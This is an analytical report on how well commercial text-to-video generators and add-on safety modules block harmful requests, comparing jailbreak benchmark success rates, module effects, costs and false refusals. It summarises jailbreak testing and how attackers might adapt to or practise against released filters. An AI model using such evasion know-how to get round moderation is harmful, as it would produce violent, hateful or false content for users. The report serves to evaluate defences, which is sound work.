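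Misinformation is harder to classify. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They report in *OpenAI's Sora* that it made realistic videos promoting 16 of 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation operations. With so few claims tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told TechNewsWorld that nobody should be surprised, since generating fake videos "is Sora 2's purpose".

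Kennedy has a point, because a false news clip often contains nothing that would be objectionable in a drama. OpenAI had made a similar point about its example of a protest scene. But a prompt that spells out a known false claim gives the vendor more information than a prompt for a protest does, and a filter could check it against a list of such claims. NewsGuard's rate doesn't show whether the vendor should do this, because that is a question of policy.

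Policies on hate differ too. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation from Australia's RMIT University, describes a civil rights group's complaint that Sora had no explicit ban on "targeted hate". The group blamed this omission for the spread of racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips. OpenAI did test its output checks on extremism and hate, but the narrower a vendor's rule is, the more offensive clips its filters can pass while working as intended.

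A fairer test of the filters would give the judge the vendor's published rules. Testers could then report two rates, one for clips that break those rules and another for clips that are harmful by the testers' own standards. The first would show how well the filters work, and the second would matter more to a business whose standards are stricter than the vendor's.

### Tests of services that people were using

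Advocacy groups and journalists have tested these products with far fewer prompts than academic teams have, but they usually say which service they used and when. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) tried 50 antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful prompts on each of four generators between August and October 2025. Sora 2 refused 60%, Veo 3 refused 20%, Hedra's Character-3 refused 4% and the original Sora refused none.

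These are refusal rates, so some of the clips produced may have been milder than the prompts. Still, they are the clearest sign that a vendor's moderation improved. On the same test, OpenAI went from refusing none of the 50 prompts with one model to refusing 30 with the next, within about two months. The improvement may be limited to hateful content, and 20 prompts still produced a video.

*AssurAI* (2025) reports that in a Korean test, Google's earlier Veo 2.0 model rarely produced extremely unsafe video, though it did worse with some styles of prompt than with others. The researchers ran each prompt only once, because Google limited them to ten generations a minute. The difference between this result and ADL's 20% for Veo 3 doesn't show that Google's moderation got worse, since the prompts, languages and scoring were all different.

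Reports from ordinary use confirm that harmful clips reached the public. According to the RMIT newsletter, misinformation researchers told the Guardian that they had generated Sora videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, even though OpenAI's terms prohibited content promoting violence. The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App* describes hateful clips circulating in the app. It also quotes a statement that automated systems scanned everything in the app's feed, in addition to the checks at generation, so the clips that people saw had passed two rounds of moderation. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counted the requests that OpenAI blocked or the clips that it removed before anyone noticed them.

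### Why there is no ranking

The studies rank generators so differently that a customer could find a test to support almost any choice of vendor. Sora 2 had the highest rate of harmful video among six generators in Zou and colleagues' main test, but it refused the most prompts in ADL's test and had the lowest rate of four generators in five of the six categories compared above in *Between Safe Boundaries*. Zou and colleagues found Kling the safest of six generators, while Liang and colleagues found it the least safe of three. Veo 3.1 did best of four on Sun and colleagues' image instructions, but its predecessor, Veo 3, produced twice as many videos as Sora 2 from ADL's hateful prompts.

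The finding that a substantial share of harmful requests succeeds is much better supported, because it doesn't depend on any one benchmark, judge or team. Human raters confirmed the high rates in Zou and colleagues' test, and NewsGuard and ADL got harmful or hateful requests past Sora 2 without using a research benchmark. Even in *Between Safe Boundaries*, where Sora 2 did well on pornography and public figures, about a third of the prompts for violence succeeded. Nova Reel's 8% rate shows that a vendor can do much better, at least on direct requests, though its maker was involved in that test.

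Nobody can responsibly quote a single rate, such as Zou and colleagues' 70%, as the share of harmful requests that commercial moderation misses. The two benchmark results for violence on Sora 2, for example, are 34% and 92%. OpenAI scheduled the Sora interface to close in September 2026, so outsiders may never find out which is closer to the true rate.

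## Whether protection measured on open models carries over to commercial ones

How often a vendor's moderation fails on its own is uncertain, but researchers can still measure what a module adds to it. They send the same prompts to the same generator with and without the module, so a strict judge or an unusually blunt set of prompts shifts both failure rates in the same direction.

A module can "carry over" from open models to commercial ones in three senses. The weakest is that a business can attach it, which is true of almost any module that handles only prompts and finished clips. A stronger sense is that the module lowers the attack success rate once attached. The strongest is that it lowers the rate by as large a share as it does on open models. A business assumes this strongest sense if it picks a module for its results on Open-Sora and expects the same on Kling.

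### What a second filter adds

On a commercial generator, the module is a second filter, and its value depends on what the vendor's filter leaves for it to catch. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts. The vendor stops 70 of them, and the other 30 produce harmful clips. The module, tested separately, catches 70 of the same 100 prompts. How many harmful clips remain depends on which 70 it catches:

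| What the module catches | Harmful clips left | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The same 70 prompts that the vendor stops | 30 | 0% |
| 70% of the prompts that the vendor stops and 70% of those it misses | 9 | 70% |
| All 30 prompts that the vendor misses, and 40 others | 0 | 100% |

In general,

with-module rate = vendor-only rate × (1 − c)

where c is the share of the vendor's misses that the module catches. The relative reduction is simply c. On an open model with no filter, the relative reduction is the share of all successful harmful requests that the module catches. The commercial result will match it only if the module is as good at catching the vendor's misses as it is at catching harmful requests in general.

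An add-on safety module should reduce unsafe output by a smaller proportion on commercial generators than on open ones, because the module and the vendor's own moderation probably both catch the blatant requests. The reduction should be smallest where the vendor is strictest.

The formula describes a module that only blocks, but a module that rewrites prompts can also let harm through. Suppose a user asks for a stabbing in such gory detail that the vendor would refuse. The module tones this down to a knife fight, the vendor allows it, and the judge still classes the clip as violent. For a rewriter, c is therefore a net figure and can be negative.

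### T2VShield on three commercial generators

Of the external modules described earlier, only T2VShield has before-and-after results on both open and commercial generators. Liang and colleagues reported these rates for jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench:

| Generator | Without T2VShield | With T2VShield | Relative reduction | Relative reduction, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora (open) | 52.9% | 17.2% | 67% | 65% |
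| Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% | 53% | 56% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% | 51% | 47% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% | 88% | 85% |

The module lowered the rate of harmful clips on all three commercial generators, and the human raters broadly agreed with the automated judge. The module removed a smaller share of the harmful clips on Pika and Luma than on Open-Sora, as expected if it overlaps with the vendors' filters, but it removed a larger share on Kling.

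According to the paper's introduction, T2VShield reduced the commercial rates "by an average of 33%". That figure is an average of percentage-point drops, and Kling accounts for about two-thirds of the combined drop. The average drop on Pika and Luma was about 16 points.

With 280 prompts, the margin of sampling error is about six points for Open-Sora's starting rate and three to four points for the rates with the module. All four drops are much too large to be due to chance. The relative reductions are less precise, with a plausible range of roughly 57% to 75% for Open-Sora and 35% to 66% for Pika. Chance could therefore explain why the reductions were smaller on Pika and Luma than on Open-Sora, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the larger reduction on Kling.

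These margins assume that Liang and colleagues ran all 280 prompts on the commercial generators. They specify 280 in their general set-up but give no separate count for the commercial tests. If they used only 50 prompts there, as they did for SafeWatch, Kling's drop would still be clear, but Pika's would barely exceed chance and Luma's would not exceed it. None of the six commercial rates corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 280. That doesn't rule out 280, because the SafeWatch rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50 either, so the team may have averaged repeated scores.

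### Why Kling went from worst to best

Kling had by far the highest rate of harmful output without T2VShield and the lowest with it. T2VShield also narrowed the spread across the four generators from 47 points to eight. Part of the explanation may be that T2VShield rewrites the prompt before Kling receives it. Kling's readiness to follow the user's original prompt then matters much less, and the rate of harmful output depends mostly on the rewriter.

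This would explain why Kling's rate fell to about the others' level, but not why it fell below theirs. The gap of about five points between Kling and Pika or Luma is close to the limit of what chance could produce with 280 prompts, and well within that limit with fewer prompts.

The counting method could also exaggerate the improvement. The 75.5% may leave out refused requests. If it does, Kling's real starting rate could have been about 29%, the rate another team found. In that case, if Kling accepted nearly all the rewritten prompts, the relative reduction would be about 69%, almost the same as on Open-Sora.

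### Simpler filters on the same generators

Liang and colleagues say that most other defences become much less effective on Kling, and they point to the high rates that remain with a word list or an image classifier. But any weak filter will leave a high rate on a generator that starts at 75.5%. The relative reductions give a fairer comparison:

| Filter | CogVideoX | Open-Sora | Pika | Luma | Kling |
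|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 21% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Toxicity classifier on the prompt | 2% | 0% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Symbols inserted into sensitive words | 15% | 2% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Image classifier on ten frames | 1% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Description of the clip, checked as text | 3% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o review of the clip | 15% | 21% | 9% | 20% | 2% |

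The word list carries over well to commercial models. It removes about a fifth of the harmful clips on the open models and a quarter on the commercial ones, including Kling. That is weak protection on both, though no weaker on Kling. The result suggests that these vendors weren't already blocking the same prompts, because the word list would then have removed little.

The three filters that check finished clips nearly stop working on Kling. This is odd, because output checks should be the easiest to move between generators. They examine the frames and don't need to predict how the generator will interpret a prompt.

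One possible explanation for the image classifier's result is that it overlaps with Kling's own moderation. Such classifiers mainly detect sexual images, so if Kling had already removed those, the classifier would have had little left to detect. But Zou and colleagues later found that 88% of pornographic prompts succeeded on Kling 2.1, so this explanation holds only if the earlier version was much stricter.

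The GPT-4o result is harder to explain because GPT-4o was both the filter and the judge. As the filter, it scored one frame per second and rejected clips that scored at least 0.6 out of 1. As the judge, it decided whether the remaining clips were harmful. If it judged consistently, the filter should have removed nearly all the clips that the judge would count as harmful, but it removed 2% on Kling and at most 21% elsewhere.

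Different thresholds or instructions could explain some borderline clips, and GPT-4o may score the same clip differently on different occasions. Neither seems likely to explain 98% of the harmful clips on Kling. Human raters also found no improvement on Kling, with 74.4% of clips harmful before the filter and 74.9% after it, so the clips really were still harmful. Either GPT-4o was very inconsistent between its two roles, or the researchers applied the filter or recorded its rejections incorrectly.

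On Pika, the rate of harmful clips, as judged by human raters, rose from 32.3% to 33.7% with the filter that describes each clip. An output filter can't make a clip harmful, so the small rise could come from generating new clips for the second test, differences between raters, or dropping rejected clips from the denominator.

T2VShield's output checks use an image classifier and a text check of the clip's description. Filters of this kind had almost no effect on Kling by themselves, so most of the 88% reduction probably came from the rewriting. Checking the clip in short segments could have helped, but on Open-Sora the complete set of output checks lowered the rate by only about seven points.

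### A consistency check on the prompts

A filter that reads only the prompt should block the same prompts on every generator, so it can be used to check whether the tests on open and commercial models are comparable.

The word list's results on Kling and Open-Sora are consistent. On Kling, the list lowered the rate of harmful clips by 18.9 percentage points, so it must have blocked at least 53 of the 280 prompts. Open-Sora produced harmful clips from about half of all prompts, so blocking those 53 should have prevented about 28 harmful clips there. The measured drop was about 30 clips.

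The toxicity classifier lowered Kling's rate of harmful clips by 13.6 points, which means it blocked at least 38 of 280 prompts, yet it made no difference on Open-Sora. If both tests used the same prompts and threshold, Open-Sora must have produced harmless clips from all 38 of those prompts, even though it produced harmful clips from more than half of the full set. It is much more likely that the commercial tests used different prompts or a different threshold. In that case, the difference between T2VShield's 67% on Open-Sora and its 53% on Pika is partly due to the change in the test.

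### Mislabelled results

The T2VShield paper's introduction lists the commercial systems as Sora, Kling and Pika, but its experiments cover Kling, Luma and Pika. The paper reports no rates for Sora, so it provides no evidence that T2VShield works on Sora.

The rate of 22.4% with the full module appears twice, for Open-Sora in the ablation and for CogVideoX in a comparison of running times. This could be a coincidence, but one of the labels may be wrong. Tests of Open-Sora at four video resolutions gave rates between 16.8% and 17.7%, which supports the 17.2% in the main results. If 22.4% belongs to CogVideoX, the relative reduction on that model was 60%.

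Liang and colleagues also report the same results for two different tests. In their SafeWatch results, T2VShield lowers the rate from 47.8% to 12.3% on CogVideoX and from 49.2% to 16.8% on Open-Sora. They later give these figures as averages for T2VSafetyBench, but their main tables show different starting rates for that test.

This makes small differences between generators hard to trust, but it doesn't erase the large reductions on Kling, Pika and Luma. Zou and colleagues cite a version of the T2VShield paper as published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026. Anyone choosing the module because of a particular figure should check that figure against that version.

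### A second test on open models

Liang, Qiu and colleagues came closest to a replication by including T2VShield in their comparison with SafeCA, a defence inside the model. Their comparison isn't independent, because Siyuan Liang led both projects, and it covers only open models.

| Generator | Without T2VShield | With T2VShield | Relative reduction | Relative reduction, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
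| Open-Sora | 52.3% | 29.5% | 44% | 37% |
| CogVideo | 62.1% | 34.3% | 45% | 35% |

Open-Sora's starting rate of harmful clips was almost the same as in the first paper, but T2VShield removed 44% of them instead of 67%. This left a rate of 29.5%, close to the 29.7% that Liang and colleagues measured when they used the rewriting and examples without the output checks. The later team may therefore have left out the output checks, although their description of T2VShield includes them. They may also have had less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

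The word list's results changed even more. On Open-Sora, it removed 20% of harmful clips in the first paper but only 4% in the second. It still removed 21% on CogVideo in the second paper. A word list has little to tune except the words, so the choice of prompts or words probably matters a great deal.

T2VShield's 51% to 53% on Luma and Pika suggests that some protection was lost in the move to commercial generators when compared with the original 67% on an open model, but suggests no loss when compared with the second test's 44% to 45%. The results for that one open model differ by more than the gap between it and Pika, so these studies can't show whether the module loses effectiveness on commercial generators.

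### TrajShield on six commercial generators

Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield, the module that predicts how a scene will develop, with 700 openly harmful prompts:

| Generator | Vendor-only rate | With-module rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% | 78% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% | 77% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% | 66% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% | 74% |
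| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% | 74% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% | 77% |

All six generators that Zou and colleagues tested are commercial, although they say that some are open-source. The results are good evidence that one module can lower the rate on many vendors' products. They don't show whether the module works as well on those products as on open models, because the team didn't test any open models.

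The advertised average reduction of 52.44% is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 75%. That is larger than T2VShield's relative reduction on Pika and Luma, but plain requests should be easier to catch than the jailbreak prompts used to test T2VShield. Zou and colleagues didn't run T2VShield for comparison, even though they describe it as the only comprehensive framework of its kind.

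As with T2VShield, adding the module brings the rates much closer together, narrowing their range from 39 points under vendor moderation alone to five. This would be expected if the number of harmful clips depends more on the rewritten prompt than on the vendor's moderation.

If so, the share of harmful requests that still succeed with the module is a better guide to what a business will get than the relative reduction. A rewriter that lets about 17% of harmful requests succeed is a large improvement on Sora 2, where 91% succeeded without it. It may add nothing on a strict generator such as Amazon's Nova Reel, which produced harmful clips from only 8% of direct requests in an earlier test, though that test used different prompts.

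The results for individual categories show the same pattern. In the nine combinations of generator and category where the vendor-only rate was 30% or less, TrajShield lowered the average rate by about a third, from 21% to 14%, compared with three-quarters overall. For copyright, the rate rose from 12% to 14% on both Kling and Veo. For harmful changes of one thing into another, the rate stayed at 20% on Kling.

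Each category had only 50 prompts, so a two-point rise is one extra clip. Selecting the lowest starting rates also selects some that were low by luck, which makes the module look less useful in those cases. Still, TrajShield is unlikely to help much on Kling or Veo if a business is mainly worried about copyright, because their own filters already stop most copyright-related requests.

On the 50 SafeWatch descriptions, TrajShield lowered the success rate to below 6% on every generator and to zero on Veo and Sora. With only 50 descriptions, the true rate on those two could still be as high as about 6% or 7%.

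The same paper compares TrajShield with two of the simpler filters from the T2VShield tests. One of them, a word list that both teams took from the same earlier study, removed 11% of harmful clips on Pixverse, 16% on Veo and 9% on Sora. All three figures are lower than the roughly 25% that Liang and colleagues measured on other commercial generators, even though openly harmful prompts should contain more forbidden words than disguised ones.

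The toxicity classifier did better than before, removing 34% on Pixverse, 51% on Veo and 25% on Sora. But these results are hard to reconcile. The drop on Veo means the classifier blocked at least 250 of the 700 prompts. That would leave at most 450 (64%) to send to Sora, yet the reported rate on Sora with the classifier is 68%. Variation between runs could explain a small discrepancy, and leaving blocked prompts out of the denominator could explain a larger one. The problem doesn't affect TrajShield's own results in the same way, because TrajShield rewrites risky prompts instead of blocking them.

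### VPA-Guard on four commercial generators

VPA-Guard, which warns the generator about harmful instructions drawn on images, leaves much higher rates than TrajShield or T2VShield. Sun and colleagues measured these on their own benchmark:

| Generator | Vendor-only rate | With-module rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 42.2% | 44% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2% | 44.9% | 45% |
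| Wan 2.7 | 100.0% | 50.2% | 50% |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 61.2% | 39% |

As with TrajShield, there is no open model to compare with, because Wan 2.7 is also closed. Testing VPA-Guard on an older, open Wan model would be informative, but it might fail there because a bare diffusion model can't act on the warning, a reason unrelated to the vendor's moderation.

The 50.2% total for Wan also looks too low. Weighting the rates for the six kinds of image instruction by the number of cases in each gives about 58%. The relative reduction would then be 42%, similar to that of the other generators.

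VPA-Guard's effect depended little on how strict the vendor was. Without the module, Veo refused about a quarter of the requests and Wan refused none, yet VPA-Guard removed a similar share of the remaining requests on both. This would be expected if the module and the vendor catch different requests, but it doesn't cleanly test how much they overlap, because VPA-Guard works by making the vendor's own system refuse requests.

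The module probably did not cause the apparent harm in one result, where the success rate on Veo for instructions that direct the camera rose from 67.6% to 73.5%. The benchmark contains 37 of these cases, and 67.6% is 25 out of 37. No number out of 37 gives 73.5%, but 25 out of 34 does, so the number of successes probably stayed the same and the rate rose because three cases were missing from the second test.

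However, the clips that were still generated were rated slightly more harmful on average, and the same happened with camera instructions on Kling. VPA-Guard doesn't protect against this type of instruction, whether or not it increases the harm.

The success rates may understate how much VPA-Guard helps with the other types, because they appear to count harmless clips as successes too. The benchmark's harmfulness score, which also reflects how harmful each clip was, fell by 73% on average, compared with 44% for the success rate. (The paper calls both reductions "absolute", but they are relative.) Many of the requests that still count as successes must therefore have produced much milder clips. How much milder is uncertain, because the automated judge is weak on finished videos.

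Comparing the papers' headline figures directly would be misleading. TrajShield's 52% is in percentage points, while VPA-Guard's 44% is relative. In relative terms, the figures are 75% and 44%. The tests also used different kinds of attack, and Sun and colleagues counted successes much more broadly. No team appears to have run both modules on the same requests, or to have independently repeated the commercial results for TrajShield, VPA-Guard or T2VShield.

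### Attackers who adapt to the module

All these results come from prompts or images that people prepared without trying to defeat the module. A determined user would see what it blocked and try something else.

Liang and colleagues describe an attacker who can see the output and keep revising the prompt, but they didn't test against one. They used fixed prompts from T2VSafetyBench. Many of these use jailbreak methods, but they predate T2VShield.

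Zou and colleagues also tested TrajShield against four other published jailbreak methods. With the module in place, the attacks succeeded between about 6% and 21% of the time, even when a method had succeeded more than 90% of the time on Sora without it. This is good evidence that TrajShield isn't limited to one style of prompt. But the paper doesn't describe changing any of the methods to get past TrajShield, so the test doesn't show how well it works against attacks designed to evade it.

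VPA-Guard's tests were more favourable to the defender because its stored examples already covered every kind of attack in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether VPA-Guard's updates could keep up with an attacker who was also learning.

Ma, Liu and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test in *SafeGen-Bench*. They checked text prompts with LLaMA-Guard and starting images with LLaVA-Guard, both general-purpose safety classifiers. The text classifier was more effective, partly because the same image, such as hands beside a knife, can begin a video of someone chopping vegetables or of someone being injured. The team then tried jailbreak methods on the classifiers themselves. That is the right kind of test, but it doesn't show how well T2VShield, TrajShield or VPA-Guard would resist such attacks.

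A user can also keep trying to get past a module, as with a vendor's filters. A module that detects the user's intent may reject every rewording, but the published rates don't show whether it does, because they measure how many prompts succeed, not how many attempts a persistent user needs.

An attacker may also be able to practise on a private copy of T2VShield. Liang and colleagues say they have released its code, including its rewriting instructions, so anyone can run it without a vendor or business noticing. A business could make such practice less useful by changing the language model or the examples, but it would then be relying on a version whose protection nobody had measured.

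## Who can install an added module, and what it costs

A module reduces harm only once someone puts it between a user and a generator. Liang and colleagues call plug-in modules "still essential" because harmful video gets past commercial moderation, but that conclusion depends on several claims:

1. Vendors' moderation lets some harmful video through.
2. An added module reduces the amount.
3. Someone between the user and the generator will run the module.
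4. The benefits justify the delay, the expense and the legitimate requests that the module spoils.
5. The vendor couldn't do as well by improving its own checks.

Tests on commercial generators support the claims about remaining risk and the modules' effect, though the exact rates are uncertain. They give much less evidence on whether anyone will run a module, whether it is worth the cost, or whether the vendor could provide the same protection itself.

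### Who could run a module

If the vendor ran T2VShield or TrajShield, the module would cover every customer. It would also become part of the built-in moderation, as CoPE-B has at Runway.

A business that offers a generator inside its own product can also add a module, but the module only covers requests that pass through that product. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests to a generator, 50 of them through one business's app, and 70% succeed with the vendor's moderation alone, producing 700 harmful clips. If a module lowers the success rate in the app to 20%, the app's users get 10 harmful clips instead of 35, and the total falls from 700 to 675. The people whose 25 clips it prevented can still go straight to the vendor. If they all do, and 70% succeed there, 17 or 18 of those clips get made anyway.

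The module is more helpful to people who never wanted a harmful clip. Someone who asks for an argument in a car park and would be upset by a fight has no reason to try the same prompt elsewhere. So a business may have good reason to use the module to protect its own users, even if it barely changes how much harmful video the generator makes overall.

A business may also want a module to protect its account. In an earlier version of its developer guidance, *Content Moderation*, Runway warned that it would suspend accounts that made too many requests its filters blocked. It advised customers who needed to avoid this to add moderation before calling the interface. A few persistent users could otherwise make everyone else in the app lose access to the generator. The best module for this purpose catches the same requests as the vendor's filters, although it would not lower the attack success rate.

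Companies that resell several generators through one interface could add one module that covers many businesses. Runware's *Content Safety* describes a check that classifies images and videos as safe or not safe for work and gives a confidence score. For video, it can examine key frames or every frame. Runware's customers can request the check through a parameter, and the company listed a standalone version as coming soon. A check for not-safe-for-work material probably wouldn't catch a false news report, though. If the check were compulsory, a customer who disliked it could buy the same generator elsewhere.

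End users have the least reason to install a module against misuse, since the people who want harmful clips would leave it off. A parent or school might want one, but would need a way to make children use it instead of the vendor's app.

### Which safeguards customers can change

According to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, requests use automatic moderation levels by default, but business customers can make the interface less strict about recognisable public figures. Runway also recommends that customers review the categories it blocks and decide what moderation, if any, they need to add.

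Resellers pass this control on to their customers. Cloudflare's *Gen 4.5*, a guide to using a Runway model through Cloudflare's cloud service, sets the public-figure threshold to "low" in an example prompt for a press conference. Runware offers the same setting. Two businesses can therefore use the same Runway model with different protection for public figures, and a test of one wouldn't give the right vendor-only rate for the other. Loosening the setting can also create a reason to add a module, since a satire company, for example, might want to allow clips of politicians but block sexual ones.

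Google gives customers less choice over Veo. The main safety setting in Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* controls which people can appear, but it has only one permitted value for each type of request. Clips generated from text can show anyone, while clips generated from images can show only adults. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, both can show only adults. None of the listed parameters makes Google's other safety filters stricter or looser.

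The older Veo 2 let customers in most regions choose whether videos generated from text could show anyone, only adults or no people. A company making landscape videos could have Google enforce a ban on people. With Veo 3.1 on this interface, the company would have to check for people itself. Vercel, a platform for software developers, still lists all three choices for customers who use Veo through Google's cloud service, so the options may depend on how customers access Veo as well as on the model.

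Vercel also lists a setting, on by default, that has Google's Gemini model enhance each prompt. A business whose module rewrites prompts would probably want to turn this off so that Gemini doesn't undo the module's changes, and should check that the setting takes effect on its version of Veo.

### Time and money

Liang and colleagues timed their defences on one H100, a high-end graphics card. Dividing their times for 100 samples by 100 gives the delay per video:

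| Check | Seconds per video |
|---|---|
| Word list | 0.001 |
| Toxicity classifier on the prompt | 0.03 |
| Image classifier on ten frames | 3.3 |
| Description of the clip, checked as text | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o review of the clip | 5.2 |
| T2VShield | 17.0 |

Liang, Qiu and colleagues later reported almost the same time for T2VShield, 17.1 seconds, but as with SAFREE's time, they may have reused the earlier measurement.

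According to Google, Veo 3.1 takes between 11 seconds and six minutes to return a video, with the longest waits at peak times. An extra 17 seconds would more than double the shortest wait but add only about 5% to the longest. The business can't avoid the delay by running all the steps at once, because the rewriting has to finish before generation starts and the output checks can't start until generation ends. A check that only blocks prompts could run during generation, as one of OpenAI's checks did for Sora, but the business might then pay for a clip it never shows.

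The computing costs little compared with the video. Vercel resells Google Cloud's Veo 3.1 from $0.20 per second of video, or $1.60 for an eight-second clip. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 17 seconds of its time costs about 1.4 cents, less than 1% of the clip's price. At $10 an hour, it would be about 3%. A small business would pay much more per clip if it rented an H100 that sat idle most of the day. A full day at $3 an hour costs as much as 45 Veo clips, so paying per request for a hosted language model might be cheaper.

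Clips that the output checks reject can cost more than running the checks. Google doesn't charge for a video that Veo's filters block, but a business pays for a finished video that its own module rejects. If the module rejected five of every 100 harmless clips, it would waste $8 of video, compared with about $1.40 for running T2VShield on all 100. Generating replacements would cost another $8 and make five users wait again.

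OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a cheaper option, a free service that classifies text and images. A business could submit the prompt and some frames from the clip. This would have repeated some of OpenAI's own checks on Sora, but with another company's generator it might catch things that company's checks miss. However, the service doesn't classify audio, which Veo 3.1 always produces. A business could transcribe any speech and submit the text, but that adds a step and could introduce errors.

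The cost of keeping a module up to date is harder to estimate. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends Gemini Omni Flash as the default and Veo 3.1 for particular uses, such as extending a scene. Both Zou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested their modules on Veo, so a business that follows Google's advice and uses Omni has no comparable results. Omni also lets users edit a clip over several turns. If a module reads only the latest instruction, such as "make him angrier", it might have no information about who he is or what he is holding. The module would have to store the earlier turns and probably the current clip.

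### Legitimate requests that a module refuses

Sun and colleagues tested VPA-Guard on 45 harmless requests, nine for each of five kinds of mark on an image. With the module on, Kling refused four requests, Hailuo and Wan refused six each, and Veo refused seven, for a total of 23 refusals in 180 attempts (12.8%). These rates are imprecise because each generator received only 45 requests. Six refusals out of 45 are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 26%, and Kling and Veo differ by only three refusals.

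Sun and colleagues don't give the refusal rates for the same harmless requests without the module, so the 12.8% could include refusals by the vendors' own filters. Without VPA-Guard, Wan refused none of the 452 harmful requests and Kling refused about two. They are unlikely to have refused the harmless ones, so the module probably caused nearly all ten of their refusals of harmless requests. Veo refused about a quarter of the harmful requests without the module, so its own filters could have caused some of its seven refusals of harmless ones.

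If one in every 100 requests with a marked image were harmful in ordinary use, then among 10,000 such requests VPA-Guard would stop about 39 harmful ones that the vendors' moderation would have allowed. It would also refuse about 1,270 harmless ones, more than 30 for each additional harmful request stopped.

The ratio could be better in real use, because the harmless test cases use the same kinds of marks as the attacks, which makes them harder to distinguish from attacks than many everyday edits are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is better suited to measuring vulnerability than unnecessary refusals. A business could get a more useful figure by running the module on a few hundred of its users' past requests before letting it block new ones.

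### Requests that come back changed

Rewriting a prompt avoids a flat refusal, but the user may get a different video from the one they asked for. Zou and colleagues looked for this problem with their 300 everyday prompts. These are the scores for how well the clips matched the prompts, with higher scores for closer matches:

| Generator | No module | Plain rewriting by a language model | TrajShield |
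|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.717 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.717 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Sora 2 | 0.715 | 0.704 | 0.716 |

TrajShield had almost no effect on Pixverse and Sora, as expected if it passes safe prompts through unchanged. Its smooth-motion scores were within 0.002 of the originals on all three generators, while plain rewriting lowered the scores by about 0.02.

The drop of 0.016 on Veo with TrajShield may have nothing to do with the module. TrajShield works on the prompt before any generator receives it, so if it had damaged harmless prompts, the scores for Pixverse and Sora should have fallen too. Results for a word list also suggest that the scores are noisy. The list lowered the score by 0.031 on Pixverse but by only 0.001 on Veo, even though it should have treated the same prompts identically.

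A few badly spoiled requests can also leave an average almost unchanged. If TrajShield ruined 15 of the 300 prompts and lowered each one's score by 0.1, the average would fall by just 0.005. A count of the prompts that TrajShield changed would be more informative, especially with examples of the changes.

T2VShield seems to alter harmless clips more often. In a test by Liang, Qiu and colleagues, clips made with and without T2VShield had a structural similarity of 0.38. A word list scored a perfect 1 on the same test because it didn't change the harmless prompts. The new clips may have been just as good, and T2VShield changed their overall visual content less than SafeCA did. But a film-maker who has spent an hour adjusting a prompt probably won't want a module to rewrite it.

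Everyday prompts also don't cover the cases where a business and its users are most likely to disagree. If a studio making a crime drama asks for two men fighting in a car park, TrajShield is supposed to turn the fight into a tense stand-off. The studio would count that as a spoiled request, but the maker of a children's app would count it as a success. The same rewrite rate could therefore be a serious drawback for the studio and the app maker's main reason to buy the module.

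### What the law requires

The law gives businesses some reasons to moderate generated video, but much of it concerns labelling or removing clips rather than filtering requests. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of video generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who make deepfakes with them to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. A business that sells a product under its own name can count as a provider even if the product is built on someone else's generator. Adding T2VShield would not meet the marking or disclosure requirements, because it doesn't label anything.

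In the United States, the Take It Down Act (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Platforms that host users' content must remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request. A module might reduce the number of these clips, but the platform would still need a way to receive requests and act on them.

China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters media, come closer to requiring a business to filter. The provider of such a service must review both users' inputs and the generated results. The rules distinguish this provider from a company that supplies the underlying technology, so a business offering a generator in its own app may have to review content even when the model comes from someone else. The review can be technical or manual, and the rules don't specify an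 external module on top of the vendor's checks.

### Whether vendors could build it in

A vendor could add T2VShield or TrajShield to its own moderation across its whole service, including its app, and adjust TrajShield's predictions to suit its generator.

VPA-Guard supports this reply particularly well because it relies on the vendor's system to refuse requests. Kuaishou, for instance, could add a similar warning to Kling's prompts without waiting for each business customer to do so.

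The existing tests compare a vendor's current moderation with the same moderation plus a module. None compares the module with an equally large effort by the vendor to improve its filters. The results are therefore a good argument for more moderation, but they don't show that it has to come from outside the vendor, so they don't justify calling the modules "essential".

Still, a business has to choose among the products on sale, and better moderation protects no one until the vendor adds it. Liang and colleagues published T2VShield in April 2025, but Zou and colleagues still found high vendor-only rates on six newer generators in 2026. Vendors may have decided that stricter checks would refuse too many legitimate requests. A refusal rate like VPA-Guard's would block many more of them across a vendor's entire service than in one app whose users rarely draw on images.

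A vendor also has to serve customers with different standards. The same generator may supply a crime drama and a children's app, and a filter strict enough for the app would block scenes the drama needs. Vendors could let each customer choose a stricter level, much as Veo 2 let customers exclude people from their videos. If a vendor doesn't offer this choice, the maker of the children's app has to add its own check or accept the vendor's standard.
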